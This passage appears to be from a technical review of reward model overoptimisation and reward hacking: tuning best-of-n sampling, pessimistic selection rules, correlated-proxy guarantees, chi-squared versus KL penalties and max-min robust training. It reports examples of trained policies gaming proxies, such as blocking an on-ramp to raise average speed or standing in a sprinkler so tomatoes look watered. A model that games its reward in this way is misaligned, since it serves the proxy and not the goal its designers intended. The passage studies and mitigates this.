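Huang and colleagues suggest that the advantage their theory predicts is hard to see on these tasks because each answer is either correct or incorrect. If a language model solves a problem 10% of the time, the policy that gives only its correct answers makes each of them exactly 10 times as likely, so there are no extreme probability ratios. In this case, best-of-n sampling is already close to the best rate. The researchers expect a larger difference when graders also assess the reasoning behind an answer,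 but leave that to future work. A small test on 128 open-ended instructions was too noisy to distinguish the two rules.

The experiments support the claim that β is easier to set than n. For a range of values of β, accuracy declined less as n grew than with best-of-n sampling, though avoiding the decline entirely usually required tuning. Some of the remaining decline occurred at small β, where the algorithm often accepted no responses. When that happened, the researchers used best-of-n sampling instead of choosing a response at random.

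### Finding the peak from true scores

Tuning β or n well requires some true scores, and HedgeTune uses them to locate the peak directly. It first replaces each proxy score with its percentile rank u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. A rank of 0.9 means that the response scores higher than 90% of them. Best-of-n sampling selects a response of rank u with probability density n · uⁿ⁻¹, whatever the reward model. If r(u) is the average true reward of responses with rank u, the average true reward of best-of-n sampling is therefore

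f(n) = the integral of r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ from u = 0 to 1.

Suppose a response at rank u in the proxy's ordering, scaled from 0 to 1, has true reward r(u) = u − u⁹. True reward rises with rank until u = 0.76, then falls to zero at u = 1. If we sample n responses and keep the one the proxy ranks highest, the expected true reward is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 9). This is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.50 at n = 3, 0.38 at n = 10 and 0.07 at n = 100. Its slope is zero when n + 9 = 3(n + 1), so it peaks at n = 3.

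In practice nobody knows r(u), so HedgeTune estimates the slope of f from the calibration set:

1. Sort the calibration responses by proxy score to obtain their ranks.
2. For a trial value of n, add up the true rewards, each multiplied by (1 + n · log u) · uⁿ⁻¹.
3. Adjust n until the sum is zero, then round it to a whole number.

The multiplier in the second step is negative for ranks below e^(−1/n), which is 0.72 at n = 3, and positive for ranks above it. Increasing n slightly makes best-of-n sampling select responses below this rank less often and responses above it more often. At the peak, the gain from one change equals the loss from the other.

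The calibration set has to be much larger than the n being considered. At n = 1,000, almost all the weight falls on the top few thousandths of the ranking, so an estimate from 12,600 responses is about as precise as an average of 25 independent true scores.

### Softer ways to select a response

Khalaf and colleagues also apply HedgeTune to two variants of best-of-n sampling. One of them, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of candidates at random, as one plus a number from a Poisson distribution, so the average number can be any value above 1. It comes very close to the best trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same average rank.

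Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one, with each candidate's probability proportional to e^(λu), where λ now controls how strongly the choice favours high ranks. At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n sampling. Like InferenceTimePessimism, it allows the level of caution to be set separately from the number of candidates.

The table compares the rules for r(u) = u − u⁹, with the proxy rank as the score. For every rule except best-of-n, it assumes a large number of candidates.

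| Rule | Best setting | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 3 | 0.50 |
| Soft best-of-n | λ ≈ 3.5 | 0.47 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β ≈ 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Pick the candidate closest to rank 0.76 | – | 0.68 |

The first three rules differ little at their best settings, but best-of-n sampling does much worse if n is too large. The second and third rules perform at the same level however many candidates they draw. The last rule does best because it targets the rank with the highest true reward, whereas the others always give higher ranks at least as much weight as lower ones. A calibration set large enough to estimate the slope of f also contains information about r(u), so using it only to choose n wastes some of that information. But targeting a single rank would require a more detailed estimate of r(u) and would be more sensitive to errors in it.

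### Is there only one peak to find?

HedgeTune looks for a point where the slope is zero, which works well if there is at most one such point. Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove that there is at most one for any bounded, non-negative true reward. Their claim, mentioned near the beginning, is false without a further condition.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for ranks from 0.3 to 0.5 and from 0.99 to 0.999, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is then

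f(n) = 0.5ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ.

| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.54 |
| 255 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |

As the number of samples n increases, the true reward falls, rises and falls again. The selected responses first move away from the group of good responses with lower proxy rewards, then reach the group with higher proxy rewards, and finally pass it. The slope is zero near n = 6 and again near n = 255. A search that stops at the first point where the slope is zero would choose almost the worst n below 1,000.

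The proof relies on a theorem that, as n grows, the average of a fixed function under best-of-n sampling can't change sign more often than the function itself does. But the proof applies this theorem to the true reward times a factor that changes with n, so the function isn't fixed.

The theorem does give the desired result if the true reward rises and then falls with rank. Such a reward crosses any given level at most twice, so its average under best-of-n sampling does too, which rules out a second peak. The slides by Khalaf and colleagues for the paper's NeurIPS 2025 presentation repeat the claim informally, without this condition on the true reward.

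The slopes of r(u) at the lowest and highest ranks also don't determine whether the average true reward rises before it falls. For example, if the true reward climbs from 0 to 1 by a rank of 0.1 and then declines steadily to 0, the slopes would suggest an initial rise in the average. Instead, the average drops immediately, from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 2, because even a random response usually ranks above 0.1.

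A safer version of HedgeTune would use a calibration set to estimate f(n) for every n of interest and pick the n with the highest estimate. This takes little more computation than finding where the slope is zero. It also helps when a single n has to serve many prompts. Each prompt's curve may peak at a very different n, so the average curve can have several peaks even if each prompt has only one.

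### How well tuning worked

Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on artificial errors. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, treated a reward model's scores as the truth, and made a proxy by reversing the order of the best summaries. In the mildest version, which reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ still beat ordinary best-of-n sampling by about 10% from around n = 50. They measured this by how often the selected summary was at least 10% better than a random one. The design of this version limited the damage, because even the summary with the highest proxy score was truly better than about 95% of the others.

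They then repeated the design of Coste and colleagues, again with 44-million-parameter proxies and either clean or noisy labels. They varied the number of training comparisons from 10,000 to 80,000 and scored 12,600 responses per prompt. The results varied considerably between runs:

- In some, the true reward rose and then fell. A tuned λ reached about the same peak as the best n, and the reward then stayed almost level as the number of candidates grew.
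- In others, it fell from the start, so the best choice was a random response (n = 1 or λ = 0).
- In a few, it fell or stayed level over small and medium n, then rose. The researchers call this reward grokking and leave the explanation to future work.

The fall was greater with noisy labels and with less training data. A rule that stops at a small n would have missed the late rise in the third group, which is another reason to estimate the whole curve.

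Khalaf and colleagues say that an ordinary parameter search can find the good settings for this experiment. A setting chosen for its true reward on a set of prompts will do well on those prompts, so the harder test is whether it also works on new ones. Khalaf and colleagues also note that their theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n, for which the usual estimates became numerically unstable. According to their conference slides, tuning also reduced overoptimisation on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult exam questions, with 8-billion-parameter reward models.

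*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several language models and reward models in a weighted ensemble and calibrates the weights on a small set of responses with true or verifiable scores. A model with less reliable scores should then get a smaller weight. The paper reports that the calibrated ensemble keeps improving as it draws more samples and outperforms best-of-n sampling.

### A separate stopping point for each reward model

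Designers often train a language model with several reward models at once, each scoring a different quality, such as relevance or fluency. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives each reward model its own stopping point, the score beyond which further increases go with a worse overall evaluation. Training then aims to bring each score to its stopping point and keep it there, instead of maximising a weighted sum of the scores.

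The method steers each reward model's average score towards its stopping point using Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that change during training. Suppose a reward model's stopping point is 0.6. While the policy's average score is 0.5, the weight on that reward model gradually increases, so training pushes the score up. If the score reaches 0.7, the weight decreases and can become negative, which pushes the score back down. Designers don't have to choose fixed weights in advance, but they must know the stopping points.

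Measuring each stopping point separately can give the wrong answer, because reward models often reward the same feature. Suppose two scores a and b both rise with the length of an answer, and the true reward is (a + b) − (a + b)²/2. If b stays at 0, the true reward peaks at 0.5 when a = 1, and the same is true of b if a stays at 0. But if training holds both scores at 1, the true reward is 2 − 2 = 0, because it peaks when the two scores add up to 1. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between reward models shifts the stopping points considerably, so they measured the points jointly.

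The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the right intent. A combination of other automatic measures replaced human judgement in the evaluation. Holding both rewards at their stopping points gave better scores than ordinary training on a weighted sum of the two.

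Finding the stopping points originally required several complete training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a version that searches for them during a single run. It adjusts the targets and keeps changes that improve the evaluation score. This saves computation, but because every adjustment depends on the evaluation score, a long search can start to overoptimise that score too.

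## How far may a policy move if proxy and true reward are only known to be correlated?

Suppose the proxy scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward. Best-of-n sampling is then certain to raise the average true reward for any n from 2 to 21. With a correlation of 0.4, this is certain only up to n = 3. These limits follow from a theorem in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), under which a policy may move further from the reference policy if it gains enough proxy reward.

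### Rewards that agree on ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behaviour they have in mind. In one of their examples, a few automated cars drive among human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained only on speed learns to block a motorway on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramp never arrive.

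A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, measured over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and r is above 0. Reward hacking can then be defined as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. This is narrower than overoptimisation, because a policy that has passed its peak true reward but is still better than the reference policy doesn't count.

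A small mean squared error m implies a high correlation r, but a high correlation doesn't imply a small error, because correlation ignores constant errors and differences in scale. If the true reward has standard deviation σ under the reference policy, the best straight-line prediction of it from the proxy has a mean squared error of (1 − r²)σ². The proxy itself is one such prediction, so m is at least that large, and 1 − r² is at most m/σ². With a root-mean-square error of 0.01 and σ = 0.1, r is at least about 0.995.

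### From a correlation to a guarantee

If we shift and scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the proxy equals noise plus r times the true reward, where r is their correlation under that policy. Under the reference policy, the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 − r², and is uncorrelated with the true reward.

Under a new policy the noise may no longer average out. Let g be the new policy's average proxy reward, which is its proxy improvement in standard deviations. Then g is r times the true improvement plus the new average of the noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the coverage coefficient minus one. So

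true improvement ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

For a policy with g = 0.9 and χ² = 1, this gives:

| Correlation r | Largest possible average noise | Guaranteed true improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | −0.041 |

With the weaker proxy, the whole gain could be noise, and the true reward could even fall slightly.

The guarantee is positive when g/√χ² is above √(1 − r²). Best-of-n sampling has a coverage coefficient of n²/(2n − 1) if there are no ties, so for normally distributed scores one can compute the largest n that passes:

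| Correlation r | Required value of g/√χ² | Largest n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | about 140 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | about 1,100 |

Beyond these values the true reward may well keep rising, but the correlation alone no longer rules out a loss.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, the average proxy reward minus λ√χ². They set λ to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, so the penalty is smaller when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward.

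The objective may allow no improvement. For every r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy raises both rewards, yet no policy has a positive guarantee. In another task with the same r, the policy with the best guarantee also has the highest possible true reward. One reason for the difference is that a correlation may come from variation the policy can't affect. Suppose half the variance of each reward comes from some prompts being easier than others, and the rewards agree completely on this half but are unrelated within each prompt. The overall correlation is 0.5, but the proxy doesn't help choose between two responses to the same prompt. The theorem gives no positive guarantee in this case, because g/√χ² can reach at most 0.71 and would have to exceed 0.87. For a language model, the correlation among responses to the same prompt is more informative.

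### Small changes in behaviour that add up

In a task with many steps, the theorem uses the χ² divergence between occupancy measures, each scaled to sum to 1. Language model training usually penalises differences between action probabilities instead, and this penalty can be small even when the policy ends up in very different states.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on differences in action probabilities can't in general guarantee an improvement, whichever of the usual divergences it uses. Their proof uses a process like the following. A system starts in a good state 99.5% of the time and otherwise in a bad one, and one action in the good state leads permanently to the bad state. The reference policy takes that action 1% of the time, and the new policy takes it 2% of the time. In the good state, the KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.004 nats, but with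 γ = 0.99, the discounted share of time in the good state falls from 50% to 33%.

The distinction disappears for a language model that gives a single response to a prompt, because the response is the only action. It matters for systems that hold long conversations or use tools, where one action affects which situations come next.

### Does the penalty work in practice?

Nobody can compute the occupancy measures directly in a large task, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate their ratio with a second network, called a discriminator. Their method, ORPO, repeats four steps:

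1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions that each visits.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy produced each record. A perfectly trained discriminator's output is the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures.
3. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward for each state and action, in proportion to the estimated ratio.
4. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

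They tested ORPO on the traffic simulator and three other multi-step tasks. In a simulated pandemic, the policy sets the level of restrictions, and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. In a diabetes simulator, the policy gives insulin, and the proxy gives more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered. For a fifth task, they trained a language model on a small reward model and treated a larger one as the true reward.

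The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
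| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, all five policies ended far below the reference policy. Penalising occupancy instead of actions helped in all four tasks where the two differ, most clearly in the diabetes simulator, where penalties on actions brought no improvement. The choice between KL and chi-squared divergence usually mattered less. It made a large difference in the tomato task, but for the language model the effect was smaller than the variation between runs. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty that counted only states did best of all the penalties, at −10.24.

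These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report each method at the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. Choosing the weight this way requires measuring the true reward, and designers who could do that would have less need for a proxy. Chi-squared penalties performed well over a wider range of weights than KL penalties, though, so their weight should be easier to set.

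### A rare error that KL divergence barely counts

The theoretical case for a chi-squared penalty is clearest when the proxy has a rare but very large error. Suppose the reference policy gives a mediocre response with probability 10⁻¹², and the proxy overrates it by one million. A new policy gives this response with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by 1,000, but its average true reward hardly changes.

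The KL divergence is 0.001 · log(10⁹) + 0.999 · log(0.999), or about 0.02 nats. A KL penalty would need a weight of about 50,000 to cancel the gain. The chi-squared divergence is about 0.001²/10⁻¹², or one million.

Under the reference policy, the error has a variance of (10⁶)² × 10⁻¹² = 1. If the true reward also has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the error, the correlation r between the proxy and true reward is 0.71, and the proxy's standard deviation is 1.41. The recommended λ is therefore 1, and the theorem's penalty, λ√χ², is 1,000, which exactly equals the gain in proxy reward.

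Kwa and colleagues, whose theorem on heavy tails generalises this example, note that a policy with such a small KL divergence is only one of many with a high objective. Training with a fixed KL penalty may go much further from the reference policy, and the result depends on how training proceeds. They consider failure likely in two common situations:

- Some training methods adjust the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target. With a limit of 10 nats, a policy could give the overrated response 38% of the time.
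- A designer may pass the average proxy reward through a function that levels off, so that further increases hardly count. A rare, huge score is then the cheapest way to reach the plateau, and it leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged.

A chi-squared penalty doesn't solve the problem for every heavy-tailed error. If scores exceed any large x with probability 1/x^1.5, their variance is infinite. Raising the probability of scores above a million from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average score with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1. The theorem excludes this case because correlation is defined only when both variances are finite.

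### When light tails or a limit on rewards helps

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's scores are light-tailed, a small KL divergence permits only a small gain in the average score. The same holds if designers cap the scores. With a cap of 10, the policy in the example above would gain about 0.01 instead of 1,000. But a cap can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues mention a system that trades shares, where profits are heavy-tailed. If its reward has a cap and a floor, the system has no incentive to make a very large profit larger or a very large loss smaller.

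The two reward models they tested mostly appeared to have light tails, but error and true reward are probably not independent. They suggest this dependence explains the decline Gao and colleagues observed, since responses with large errors may have features that people dislike.

One of their footnotes has an example of how dependence can matter even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average have a normal error with variance 4, and the proxy scores all others correctly. Selecting for high scores increasingly finds mediocre responses with lucky errors. Among responses with a proxy score above 1, the average true reward is 0.74. It falls to 0.57 for scores above 2 and to 0.32 for scores above 4. (For extremely high scores, the average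 approaches 1, instead of 0 as the footnote claims. If the error were independent, it would grow without limit.)

The proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.52 in this example. So even with light tails, a positive correlation doesn't prevent overoptimisation, and the policy still needs a limit on how far it moves.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is valid but usually lower than necessary. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case for each policy. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and find the one under which the policy does worst. They then train for the policy whose worst case is best, a max-min problem.

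To solve the adversary's part, write the true reward as r times the proxy plus a remainder. Both rewards again have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The first part is worth r · g to the new policy, whatever the adversary does. The adversary controls only the remainder, which has variance 1 − r² and must be uncorrelated with the proxy. The most damaging remainder is lowest for the actions whose frequency has risen most, after allowing for the part of the rise that follows the proxy in a straight line. The policy's worst-case improvement is then

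r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

For the policy with g = 0.9 and χ² = 1, this bound is 0.46 when r = 0.8, compared with 0.375 from the earlier bound. When r = 0.4, it is −0.040 instead of −0.041. The formula is again the worst case over an angle, with r as the cosine and each action weighted by how often the reference policy takes it.

Squaring both sides shows that the exact worst case is positive when g² exceeds (1 − r²)χ². This is the same condition as before, so the new method can't certify any policy that the old bound couldn't. The new method does give a larger guarantee for the policies that pass, and it may rank them differently.

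### What max-min training gained

Liu and colleagues compared max-min training with ORPO on their own versions of the five tasks. The worst-case columns show the improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations, under the most damaging reward.

| Task | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
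| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Max-min training improved the worst case in every task, often by a very large margin, but its true reward was lower than ORPO's in three of the five. ORPO has an advantage on true reward because its penalty weight was chosen using the true reward, and max-min training has an advantage on the worst case because it optimises that measure directly.

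All the worst cases are negative, though. The reference policy has a worst case of exactly 0 on this scale, so by the method's own measure, keeping it would have been safer than using any of the trained policies. By the formula, the max-min policy for traffic had a chi-squared divergence of about 80,000, far too large for any guarantee at r = 0.3, the value used there. The five policies did beat the reference policy on the actual true reward, but this was an experimental result that didn't follow from the theorem.

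A test with many possible true rewards gives better evidence for robustness. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 different weightings of the true reward's features at each of several correlations. Over a wide range of correlations, the max-min policies had the highest average reward and the smallest variation.

Part of the difference from ORPO comes from the discriminator. ORPO's original version trains the discriminator too little, so it underestimates how unusual some behaviour is. In the traffic task, training it more roughly halved the time ORPO's policy spent in situations that the reference policy does not visit. However, the true reward got worse with the extra training, both in this task and in the tomato task.

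Liu and colleagues also tested a less cautious version in which the adversary may only reweight known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. With the proxy's own features, the worst case was positive in both tasks where they tried it, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But the true reward used a feature that the proxy lacked, and with the right features the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The restriction therefore helps only if designers know what the true reward depends on. It also makes the adversary's choice easier to interpret. In the traffic task, the adversary put most of the weight on the distance between cars against the max-min policy, which shows designers where the proxy most needs attention.

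### Estimating the correlation

Designers can estimate r by sampling states and actions from the reference policy and getting their true rewards, for example from experts. This is easier than measuring the projected angle, which requires a uniform sample of all possible actions. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end of a confidence interval for r. If 100 samples have a correlation of 0.8, the standard 95% lower limit is about 0.73, and the largest safe n for best-of-n sampling falls from 21 to 13.

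If designers assume too high a value for the correlation r, the penalty is too weak. Suppose they assume r = 0.8 and use n = 21, but the correlation is only 0.4. In the worst case, the policy's true reward is then 1.5 standard deviations below the reference policy's.

A sample can also miss a rare error. If it misses the one-in-a-trillion response from the earlier example, and the proxy scores everything else correctly, the estimated correlation would be 1 and the recommended penalty would be zero. The usual confidence interval doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that the rewards are roughly normal.

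Without true scores, Liu and colleagues tried values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose one mostly by the resulting worst case. They suggest starting with a moderate value, since 0.3 or 0.4 worked well for traffic and tomatoes. The diabetes task needed 0.8 or 0.9, so this advice may not carry over. They also propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all plausible values of r, but they do not test this.

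In theory, setting the assumed correlation r too low should only make the policy too cautious. But in the experiments, training with r = 0.1 produced a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy in all four tasks where this result is reported. In the tomato task, the true reward was 0.13, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. If the actual correlation was at least 0.1, exact optimisation could not have caused such a loss, so it must have come from errors in the estimated ratios or from the training.

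### Better than the start, but how close to the best?

The theorem guarantees only an improvement over the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the new policy is guaranteed to be nearly optimal if the reference policy is. In general, the new policy's regret is at most the reference policy's regret minus the guaranteed improvement.

Limiting χ² divergence can leave most of the reference policy's regret in place. Suppose one response is worth 1, all the others are worth 0, and the reference policy gives the good one with probability 0.0001. A policy with a χ² divergence of at most 10 can raise this probability by at most √(10 × 0.0001), or about 0.03. The best such policy earns more than 300 times the reference policy's expected reward, but its regret is still about 0.97. In the pandemic task, training with a χ² penalty on occupancy achieved only about 11% of the improvement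 from training on the true reward.

If r is known exactly and training finds the policy with the best worst case, the three-line argument for pessimistic rules also limits regret against other policies. In standard deviations of the true reward, the regret is at most 2√(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²), where χ² and g are now those of the comparison policy. If χ² is 10, this limit can be as high as 3.8 standard deviations at r = 0.8 and 0.9 at r = 0.99. A correlation can therefore be high enough to rule out a loss but far too low to guarantee a small regret.
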